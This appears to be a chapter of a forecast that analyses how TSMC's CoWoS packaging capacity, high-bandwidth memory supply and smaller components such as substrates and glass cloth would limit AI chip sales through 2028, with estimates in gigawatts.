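Past forecasts are a further reason not to assume a slowdown too early. Dean and the Metaculus forecasters both expected less computing power than companies later bought. Epoch AI's projection of hyperscaler spending has been more accurate. Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that this spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with its projection.

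Rubin could raise growth in computing power in 2027 even if factories make few additional chips. Patel expected Nvidia to sell it in very high volume that year, with about three times the performance of Blackwell at 1.5 to 2 times the price. A dollar would then buy 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power. This is an improvement of 22 to 41 per cent a year over the two years between generations, close to the historical rate, but most of it would appear in 2027 as customers switched. Sales in H100e could therefore grow unusually fast in 2027 and more slowly in 2028 without any change in the longer trend.

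## Advanced packaging and the smaller components

Advanced packaging, which joins an AI chip's logic dies to its memory, held back production more than any other step in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has more than tripled its packaging capacity since the end of 2024, but customers still want more than it can supply.

### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is also the order of assembly. TSMC starts with the interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries wiring but does no calculating. It prints the wiring for many interposers on one 300 mm wafer and adds vertical copper connections so power and signals can pass through the silicon.

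Machines then set tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer and bond them to it with thousands of microscopic solder bumps. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the vertical connections show, and saws the wafer into separate units. It mounts each unit on a substrate, a small multilayer board whose wiring spreads the very fine connections out to a spacing that an ordinary circuit board can match. The package then gets a lid and final tests.

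TSMC uses this older form of the process, called CoWoS-S, for Nvidia's Hopper chips and for most TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which allows larger packages by replacing the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in a layer of resin.

In an ordinary package, the die sits directly on the substrate with no interposer, and the substrate's wires are much coarser than wires on silicon. A single HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, so the eight stacks in a Blackwell package need more than 8,000, plus the links between its two logic dies. Conventional packaging can't fit that many connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

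TSMC can't recover the parts of a package once it has bonded them together, so if the package fails its test, working logic dies and memory are scrapped with it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the AI chips produced for the four largest US designers in 2025 used $38.5 billion worth of logic and memory and $8.3 billion worth of packaging. On average, then, a failed package wastes more than four dollars' worth of logic and memory for every dollar of packaging.

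Few packages now fail. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of CoWoS-S packages work, and a somewhat smaller share of CoWoS-L packages. In May 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported a yield above 98 per cent. Higher yields could add only about 2 per cent to output, so nearly all future growth has to come from new machines and buildings.

### How the tightest constraint moved to memory

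Epoch AI compared the number of parts used in AI chips in 2025 with the number the world could make. The study covers four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) and three inputs: logic wafers of the 3 nm to 5 nm generations, HBM, and CoWoS packaging.

The study begins with Epoch AI's database of chip sales. Factories use the inputs well before a designer sells the chip, so the study dates demand for logic dies about 16 weeks before the sale, and demand for packaging and memory about 8 weeks before. The chips sold in 2025 therefore used logic wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. The study also adds the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD had in stock, which it infers from their accounts.

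The next step is to convert chips into parts. For packaging the formula is:

CoWoS wafers = number of chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

A million chips need about 64,000 wafers if each wafer holds 16 chips and 97 per cent of packages work. The formulas for logic and memory also divide by the share of packages that work, because the good parts in a failed package are lost.

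On the supply side, Epoch AI estimates logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, and measures memory in dollars, using Micron's estimates of the total market. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the study gives each one a range, draws random values from all the ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and reports the median with a 90 per cent interval.

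The four designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. A designer that needs more logic wafers can outbid the makers of phone and PC chips for them. Other buyers used so little CoWoS capacity and HBM that outbidding them would have gained the designers little, so the designers had to wait for suppliers to expand.

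In May 2026 Epoch AI released a more detailed version that estimates each quarter separately. It puts the designers' share of CoWoS at 98 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. After TSMC opened new lines, the share fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from 64 per cent in late 2024 to 97 per cent a year later. Epoch AI concludes that memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025.

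The estimates for the quarters that show the change most clearly are also among the least certain. Epoch AI warns that its packaging estimate for early 2025 depends heavily on the assumed time lags, and its memory estimate for late 2025 on how it interprets Nvidia's stock of unfinished chips. The memory share also rose partly because US export controls removed Chinese buyers from the market. But the estimates for whole years are close to outside figures. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, compared with 80,000 in one outside estimate and 96,000 in JP Morgan's, which may include other Broadcom customers.

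Other companies used some of the remaining 16 per cent of CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-L stayed scarce for Blackwell in mid-2025 while unsold stock of CoWoS-S built up. In 2026 the shortage was general again. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). It was still short in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Packaging was still a constraint, though memory had become a tighter one.

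### TSMC's capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC has given only a growth rate for its CoWoS capacity, and the figures in wafers a month all come from analysts, equipment suppliers and the press. In May 2026 TSMC forecast that this capacity would grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). That is about a nineteenfold increase in five years.

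Investors cited by TrendForce expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its estimate for the same date from 120,000 to 140,000. For 2027, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) attributes its figure to "market chatter", while HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) describes 200,000 as TSMC's target. For 2028, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) summarises a Taiwanese press report that TSMC plans to double its capacity from 130,000 to 260,000.

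| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Analysts, collected by Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | Analysts, collected by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | Analysts, collected by Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times | Investors and Mizuho |
| 2027 | About 200,000 | 1.5 times | Market reports of TSMC's target |
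| 2028 | About 260,000 | 1.3 times | Press report of TSMC's plan |

These figures are consistent with TSMC's growth rate. If capacity grows 80 per cent a year and reaches 200,000 in 2027, it would have been about 10,600 in 2022, a little below the estimate for the end of 2023.

If its capacity grows steadily from one year-end to the next, TSMC can process about 1.2 million wafers in 2026, 2 million in 2027 and 2.8 million in 2028. The investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) expected almost the same, 1.3 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027.

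Earlier forecasts have been both too high and too low. In October 2024 TechPowerUp reported a supply-chain forecast of 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, but TSMC ended 2025 at about 70,000. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI used a range of 90,000 to 110,000, and estimates made since June are about 30 per cent higher. The slowdown in the table may therefore partly reflect that TSMC has settled little of its 2028 expansion.

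Some of the new capacity will go to chips that aren't AI accelerators. Mizuho raised its estimates because of rising demand for server processors, the general-purpose chips that work alongside accelerators and run much of the software for AI agents. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's processors to take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

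### Why wafers overstate the growth

Packages are getting larger, so fewer of them fit on a wafer. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is about 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

A Blackwell package holds two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks of 121 square millimetres each. With gaps and margins, they take up about 2,800 square millimetres, or 3.3 reticles. A 300 mm wafer has 25 times that area, but because it is round and the packages are rectangular, only about 16 fit in straight rows with a 3 mm margin at the edge.

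Rubin has about 2.4 times as much logic silicon as an H100, by Dean's estimate. With eight memory stacks of the same size as Blackwell's, its package needs just under 4 reticles, and about 14 fit on a wafer. The same calculation gives these results for other sizes:

| Package | Size in reticles | Packages per wafer | Share of the wafer's area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | 30 | 73% |
| Blackwell | 3.3 | 16 | 64% |
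| Rubin | 3.8 | 14 | 65% |
| Largest in production in 2026 | 5.5 | 10 | 67% |
| In development | 9 | 5 | 55% |
| Planned for 2028 | 14 | 2 or 3 | 34% or 51% |

TSMC's packaging capacity, measured in wafers, should grow about fourteenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2027. If the lines made only H100s at the start and make only Rubins at the end, the number of packages would grow only about sixfold, because each wafer yields fewer Rubins than H100s. Total computing power would grow much more than sixfold, because each Rubin has several times the computing power of an H100.

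The largest packages, however, do waste capacity. TrendForce reports that TSMC's planned 14-reticle package will hold about 10 logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. A wafer would fit two or three of these packages, or 20 to 30 logic dies, compared with 32 logic dies on a wafer of Blackwells.

Larger packages also slow the production line. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the machines process fewer wafers an hour and testing takes longer when each package is bigger and holds more memory stacks. A line that could process 10,000 wafers of Hopper packages a month may therefore process fewer wafers of Rubin packages.

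### Machines, buildings and prices

Suppliers of packaging machines quoted lead times of at least seven to nine months in July 2026, according to Chen. HardverFokusz.hu put them at six to eight months in October. TSMC can therefore order machines in late 2027 and still have them by the middle of 2028. Buildings limit capacity more, because a new plant takes about three years to reach full output. Most of the packaging capacity for 2028 must come from plants that TSMC had begun by 2026.

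TSMC is building quickly. Its contractors work around the clock at nearly all its new plants, and it gave suppliers a much larger forecast of the machines it would need in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). But in July those suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to allocate the orders, and Chen reported fears that the wait would delay deliveries. In October TSMC said it would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

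Money is less of an obstacle to packaging than to making logic wafers. TrendForce reports that a given amount of packaging capacity requires less investment, because packaging lines don't need EUV lithography machines, which cost more than $150 million each.

In late October the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that TSMC was preparing to raise CoWoS prices by up to 20 per cent. TSMC had not confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported in October that other packaging companies were planning increases of 10 to 20 per cent.

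An increase of that size would hardly reduce demand. Epoch AI puts the price of CoWoS-L at $17,000 a wafer, or about $1,100 for each Blackwell package. A 20 per cent rise would add a little over $200 to the cost of a chip that sells for more than $30,000. The report is better evidence that packaging is scarce than that the number of chips will change.

### Alternatives to TSMC's CoWoS

The nearest substitutes for TSMC's packaging are companies that package and test chips for others, chiefly Amkor and ASE, which owns the Taiwanese packager SPIL. TrendForce cites an estimate that such companies would add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If that capacity runs for all of 2028, it can process about 660,000 wafers, roughly a quarter of TSMC's output. TSMC's figures may already include some of these wafers, because TSMC sends part of its work to these companies for the later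 steps. AsiaAI.FYI reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC is also receiving orders that TSMC can't take.

Intel's method, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate only where two dies need a dense connection. This uses much less silicon and avoids the problem of fitting large rectangles on a round wafer. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is offering a version called EMIB-T for custom chips from companies such as Google and Amazon. SemiMedia reports that some customers also see Intel's US factories as an advantage.

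EMIB's output in 2028 depends mostly on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 13 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and Amazon about 7 per cent. If they moved half their chips to EMIB, they would free about a tenth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for others. That is probably near the upper limit for 2028, since designers choose a packaging method early and Intel would have to make very large packages in volume for the first time. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing five-reticle packages with very good yields, and that he believed no other company could.

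TSMC is also developing panel-level packaging, which replaces the round wafer with a large rectangular panel. Rectangular packages fill a panel with little waste, so the method would help most with the 9- and 14-reticle packages. Panel-level packaging will contribute almost nothing in 2028. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans pilot production for the middle of 2027 and full production between 2028 and 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman chips first. In 2025, TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* gave a similar date, between the end of 2028 and early 2029. The industry also lacks settled standards for panels, according to TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report*.

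TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona will come too late as well. TrendForce gives a date of 2029.

According to TrendForce, investors expected the shortage of CoWoS to shrink from about 20 per cent in June 2026 to 10 per cent by the end of the year, and to ease further in 2027. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* was more pessimistic, reporting in December that packaging supply would probably remain tight through 2027 and 2028. Both could be right, because a smaller shortage would still leave some orders unfilled.

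### Substrates, glass cloth, circuit boards and optics

A finished package needs several cheaper parts, and a shortage of any of them can delay a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The substrate consists of layers of an insulating film called ABF around a core that contains glass cloth. Silicon barely expands when it heats up, while resin expands a lot. Without the cloth to stiffen the core and limit its expansion, the substrate would bend and crack the solder joints. Larger packages need more substrate and bend more easily, so demand for the best cloth is rising faster than the number of chips.

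The Japanese company Nittobo is effectively the only qualified supplier of T-glass, the top grade of this cloth, according to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*, a blog summary of trade reports. Substrate makers expected T-glass supplies to fall 10 to 20 per cent short in 2026, and supplies of high-end glass cloth in general to fall more than 40 per cent short in the second half of the year. Nittobo's new capacity opens at the end of 2026, with shipments in 2027.

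The circuit boards that hold the finished packages inside the server are also scarce. In June, Borecraft put the wait for them at more than 20 weeks. In December, EconoTimes reported that Broadcom had named circuit boards and optical components as limits on its supply. The optical components turn electrical signals into light, so that fibre can carry data between servers too far apart for copper cable. They contain lasers, and 张 reported that an analyst on TSMC's October earnings call listed the tight supply of lasers for networks among the possible limits on AI, along with HBM, ABF and packaging.

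A shortage of substrates directly reduces chip sales, because TSMC and its partners can't finish packages without them. During a shortage of circuit boards or optics, designers can still make and sell chips, but data-centre companies can't connect them, so the delay between delivery and operation grows.

None of these shortages looks likely to be the main limit on AI chip sales in 2028. Sales grew about 2.5-fold in 2026 despite the shortage of glass cloth. The parts cost little compared with the chip, so buyers can afford to fund new factories, and some have already signed multi-year contracts for substrates. Glass cloth is the most worrying shortage because supply depends so heavily on one company, Nittobo. If its expansion ran a year late, buyers would have few other sources of the top grade.

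### What packaging would allow in 2028

The packaging lines' past output gives a rate for converting wafers into gigawatts. The chips sold in 2026 need about 33 GW, including power for servers and cooling. They were packaged about eight weeks before sale, between November 2025 and October 2026. TSMC could process about 1.1 million wafers in that time, which works out to 30 GW per million wafers.

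An estimate based on package size gives a similar answer. The 16 Blackwell packages from one wafer need 38 to 45 kW, including servers and cooling. If 85 per cent of wafers go to AI chips and 2 per cent of packages fail, each million wafers adds 32 to 37 GW of demand. The true figure should be a little lower, because many of the chips that Google and Amazon design use less power.

TSMC should be able to process about 2.6 million wafers for chips sold in 2028. At 30 GW per million wafers, those chips would need about 80 GW. Including the outside packagers barely changes this total if their capacity stays at its 2026 level. They add wafers in 2028, but they also packaged some of the chips sold in 2026, which lowers the estimate of gigawatts per wafer.

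The total could be as low as 60 GW. TSMC fell about 12 per cent short of the forecast for 2025, and a similar shortfall in 2028 would bring 80 GW down to 70. If server processors and other products also took more of CoWoS, cutting AI chips' share from 85 to 75 per cent, the total would fall to about 62 GW.

A higher figure is possible because newer chips use more power for their size. If Rubin is three times as fast as Blackwell, as Patel expects, and efficiency improves by 30 per cent a year over the two years between them, each Rubin will draw about 1.8 times as much power. A wafer of Rubins would then need about 60 kW, a third more than a wafer of B300s. If most chips sold in 2028 used that much power per wafer, the same packaging lines could supply chips drawing about 105 GW in total. Moving half of Google's and Amazon's chips to EMIB would add about 10 GW more, if Intel could package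 them.

The best estimate is 80 GW, with a range of 60 to 105 GW. That is just enough for sales to double in both 2027 and 2028, which would require 78 GW in 2028, but not for sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which would require 120 GW.

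## High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from wafers they could otherwise use for ordinary memory. They can add little wafer capacity before new factories open in 2027 and 2028. Until then, more HBM for AI chips mostly means less memory for phones, computers and other servers.

### How HBM is made

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell, DRAM, as the main memory of a phone or computer. Manufacturers add thousands of vertical copper connections through the silicon of each die, then grind down the back of the wafer until the copper is exposed.

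Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack 8, 12 or 16 memory dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the AI chip. A common memory die holds 3 gigabytes, so a stack of 12 holds 36. In HBM4, the generation entering use in 2026, the whole stack has to fit into about 775 micrometres, which is about the thickness of a new wafer. With 16 memory dies, that leaves roughly 45 micrometres for each layer and its joint, which is thinner than most human hair.

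One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer works with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per layer, 92 per cent of 8-layer stacks work, 89 per cent of 12-layer stacks and 85 per cent of 16-layer stacks. At 98 per cent per layer, only 72 per cent of 16-layer stacks work. Manufacturers can reduce the losses by testing dies before stacking them and by adding spare connections, but a taller stack also wastes more good dies when it fails.

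HBM also needs more silicon per gigabyte, even before any losses. A 3-gigabyte HBM die covers about 121 square millimetres, roughly twice the area of ordinary memory of the same capacity, because the vertical connections and extra data circuits take up space. Patel's interviewer said that, with size and losses combined, HBM yields a quarter to a third as many bits from the same wafer area. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) estimates that HBM costs roughly three times as much to make as ordinary DRAM.

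### Why AI chips need it

An AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. At each step of generating text, the chip must read the weights it needs from memory, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. If the memory is slow, the calculating circuits sit idle.

Memory speed depends on how many data connections fit along the edge of the chip. By Patel's figures, an HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and has 2,048 connections, twice as many as HBM3E. Each makes about 10 billion transfers a second:

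2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte = about 2.5 terabytes a second

Ordinary DDR5 memory fits 64 to 128 connections into the same space and delivers at most 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. A chip could therefore read 200 gigabytes of weights from eight HBM4 stacks in a hundredth of a second, but would need at least a fifth of a second with DDR5 on the same edge.

AI companies could get more memory per wafer by accepting slower chips, but Patel doubted they would. He estimated that Anthropic could already cut the price of a model by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed, and said it had not done so because nobody wants a slow model. But he was speaking in early 2026, and much higher HBM prices would make slow models more attractive.

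Memory per chip has risen quickly. The figures for Rubin and Rubin Ultra below come from Nvidia's announcements, and the last column uses Dean's and Patel's estimates of Rubin's speed:

| Chip | HBM per chip (GB) | HBM per H100e (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 (2024) | 141 | 141 |
| B300 (2025) | 288 | 114 |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 | 38–48 |
| Rubin Ultra (planned for 2027) | About 1,000 | 67–85 |

Rubin has more than twice the computing power of the B300 but no more memory, so a given supply of HBM supports more computing. Rubin Ultra would reverse part of that gain. Nvidia also cut the HBM4 speed it specifies for Rubin by 13 per cent so that more of the memory makers' output would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026).

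### What AI companies pay for memory

Micron estimates that the HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts the market at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than four times its size in the first quarter of 2024. In December 2025 Micron expected growth of about 40 per cent a year until 2028, which would bring the market to $49 billion in 2026. That is probably too low, because the chips sold in 2026 need about twice as much power as those sold in 2025. If HBM spending also doubled, it would reach $70 billion.

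Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent, smaller components fell from 15 to about 10 per cent, and logic dies stayed near 13 or 14 per cent. If the cost estimates for all the components are wrong in the least favourable directions, memory's share could have been between 42 and 62 per cent at the start and between 54 and 73 per cent at the end. These ranges overlap, but one would expect memory's share to rise when memory per chip doubles.

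Even so, HBM was surprisingly cheap in 2026. Buyers and makers usually fix its price for a year at a time, and many agreed on 2026 prices before the shortage became severe. HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as ordinary server memory, and TrendForce (2025) expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. By the second quarter, HBM was already selling at nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights.

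At equal prices per gigabyte, a wafer of HBM earns only a quarter to a third as much as a wafer of ordinary memory. Makers can therefore threaten to move wafers back to ordinary memory if HBM buyers refuse to pay more, as Wccftech explains in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. In *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to be several times higher in 2027.

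In November TrendForce gave a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin would cost $6,900 to $12,700. Nvidia sells about 8 million chips a year at its late-2026 pace. If all of them were Rubins, Nvidia would need $55 billion to $100 billion of HBM a year, well above the world HBM market in 2025.

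### Suppliers and new factories

All three makers had effectively sold out their HBM by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia's share of the world's supply had grown from roughly 45 per cent in early 2024 to over 75 per cent in late 2025. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines to equip them.

SK Hynix said in October 2026 that long-term contracts covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Nexithon Technologies reports that these contracts are with 14 customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, and that requests for HBM are more than twice what SK Hynix can supply. Reports that the company had sold out through 2029, including Schoon (2026, *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*), count contracts still under negotiation,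 which customers can abandon if their plans change.

The shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers lost money and stopped building factories. Patel said prices did not recover strongly until 2025, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. A factory takes about two years to build, so he expected little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. In March 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) also attributed the shortage to a lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines.

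The announced opening dates fit that timetable. SK Hynix opened its M15X factory in 2025 and was already installing equipment there, according to Alpha Spread. Its much larger site at Yongin could add to supply from 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). By early 2026, Micron had announced that its Idaho factory would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start its fifth factory at Pyeongtaek in 2028. New factories take several quarters to reach full output, so those that open in 2028 will add little memory for chips sold that year.

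SK Hynix could afford to build faster. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on its stake in the flash-memory maker Kioxia. More money can't produce a finished cleanroom within a year, but the modest budget also suggests that the company is wary of another memory downturn like the one in 2023.

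### The effect on phones, computers and ordinary memory

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose steeply from late 2025. TrendForce expected them to rise 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of that year (SemiMedia, *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply*, 2025). It then forecast increases of up to 63 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (TweakTown, *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*), 13 to 18 per cent in the third and 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth. At the top of these 2026 ranges, prices would have more than doubled between March and December. In American shops, a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit that cost around $100 in mid-2025 averaged about $675 in November 2026 (Pritchard, *RAM Prices in 2027*, 2026).

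HBM was only part of the cause, as AI agents have also raised demand for server CPUs, which use ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) reports that servers used to have one CPU for every eight GPUs but are moving towards one for every four, and that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have one for every two.

Higher memory prices hurt makers of cheap phones most, because memory is a larger share of those phones' cost. Patel estimated in early 2026 that the cost of the DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Apple can pass some of that increase on to its customers, but makers of cheaper phones have less room to raise prices. His analysts reported that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving production of low-end and mid-range models. He expected world phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in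 2027.

By the third quarter, phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce. Their cutbacks did little to end the shortage, because data-centre companies bought the memory they gave up. Similarly, in late 2026 some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server memory, and North American cloud companies took up much of it, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

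### How much more can go to AI

Memory diverted from phones can supply relatively few AI chips, because each Rubin GPU needs as much memory silicon as about 150 iPhones. The GPU's HBM takes as much wafer area as about 1,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. A 72-GPU Rubin rack also contains 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, or 750 gigabytes per GPU.

Patel expected phone sales to fall by 300 million in 2026. If each missing phone would have had 6 gigabytes of memory, that drop would free 1.8 billion gigabytes, enough for about a million Rubins and their servers, which would need 4 to 5 GW. The chips sold in 2026 need 33 GW, so the drop in phone sales alone can't free enough memory for another doubling. The expensive phones that remain also hold the most memory, and their makers are securing supplies. EconoTimes reported in November that Apple was close to a multiyear DRAM contract with Samsung.

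Buyers of AI chips can tolerate high HBM prices. An increase from $3 to $5.50 per gigabit adds about $5,800 to the cost of a Rubin, or roughly 8 to 10 per cent of its likely price. Since Rubin should offer 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power per dollar as Blackwell, most buyers would still get more for their money.

The total memory bill is harder to absorb. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would take 47 per cent of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. TrendForce expected that expenditure to grow by 50 per cent in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything else, including logic chips, buildings and power, would fall by about 9 per cent (0.32 × 1.5 ÷ 0.53 = 0.91), and cloud companies would have little equipment in which to install the additional memory. They would probably resist price increases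 before prices rose that far.

There are signs that they have begun to. In November, TrendForce cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.153 trillion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). That would still be 69 per cent more than in 2026.

### Whether the shortage will end in 2027

TrendForce now expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter of 2027, then more slowly each quarter until they level off in the second half. In its central forecast, prices start to fall in early 2028; in its pessimistic forecast, they start to fall in late 2027. Some buyers are reconsidering their plans because of uncertainty about US policy on data centres and about Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud companies, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

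Flat memory prices in 2027 would still be very high, so they would not mean that memory was plentiful. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that in October 2026 industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. The makers were restricting shipments, so this forecast reflects what buyers can get more than how much the factories produce.

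SK Hynix expects a much longer shortage. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). By July 2026 its chief executive was calling 2027 the worst year and predicting that the shortage would last until 2030, according to Roach's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026). But a memory maker gains from such forecasts, because customers who fear a long shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices. Investors seem less convinced, as the company's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak by late October.

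The industry's history also gives reason for doubt, since memory makers expanded during the booms of 2017–18 and 2021–22 and prices collapsed after both. Still, forecasters have predicted a fall in prices too early in this cycle. In September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) predicted that prices would decline from early 2026, but soon afterwards they began one of their steepest rises on record.

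A shortage through most of 2027 is very likely, because hardly any new factories will be producing in volume by then. A glut is possible in 2028, but probably only if data-centre companies cut their orders. Memory would then be cheap because something else, such as money or electricity, was limiting the number of AI chips.

### What memory would allow in 2028

Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 DRAM wafers. A rough check gives about 135,000. A Rubin and its share of the rack need as much memory silicon as about 1,750 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, a modern wafer yields roughly 3,000 gigabytes, and each Rubin uses 4.3 kW, including servers and cooling. Patel's figure may be higher because it includes memory elsewhere in the data centre.

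The number of wafers per gigawatt could also rise. Rubin Ultra would have twice as many logic dies as Rubin but about 3.5 times as much HBM. If its power doubles with the number of dies, HBM per gigawatt would grow by more than three quarters. Denser memory would offset part of that growth, so 200,000 wafers per gigawatt is a reasonable upper figure.

World DRAM capacity was about 2 million wafers a month in 2025, of which Chinese makers, who supply little to the main AI chip designers, had roughly 300,000. If the other 1.7 million grows by 5 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027, and the first new factories add a little more, the makers could produce about 2 million wafers a month for chips sold in 2028, or 24 million over the year. The gigawatts then depend on how much of this goes to AI chips and their servers:

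| Share of wafers going to AI | At 135,000 wafers per GW | At 170,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71 GW | 56 GW | 48 GW |
| 50% | 89 GW | 71 GW | 60 GW |
| 60% | 107 GW | 85 GW | 72 GW |

At Patel's rate, the chips sold in 2026 used about a quarter of the wafers made outside China. Raising that share to half would leave other products with about 24 per cent fewer wafers than in 2026. If memory makers fit 15 per cent more bits on a wafer each year, those products would still get about as much memory as in 2026, although far less than their makers would buy at normal prices. A share of 60 per cent would require further cuts, mostly in phones and PCs, whose makers have already made the easiest ones.

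New factories affect the estimate less than the share of wafers that goes to AI. If new factories added nothing in time for chips sold in 2028, the middle estimate would fall only from 71 to 66 GW, while a change of ten percentage points in AI's share would move it by about 14 GW.

The best estimate is that the supply of high-bandwidth memory will allow 70 GW of chips in 2028, with a range of 50 to 90 GW. That is a little less than the 80 GW that packaging would allow, and about a tenth less than the 78 GW that new chips would need if the computing power sold each year doubled in both 2027 and 2028. After those two doublings, new chips would need less than four times the 33 GW needed in 2026, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

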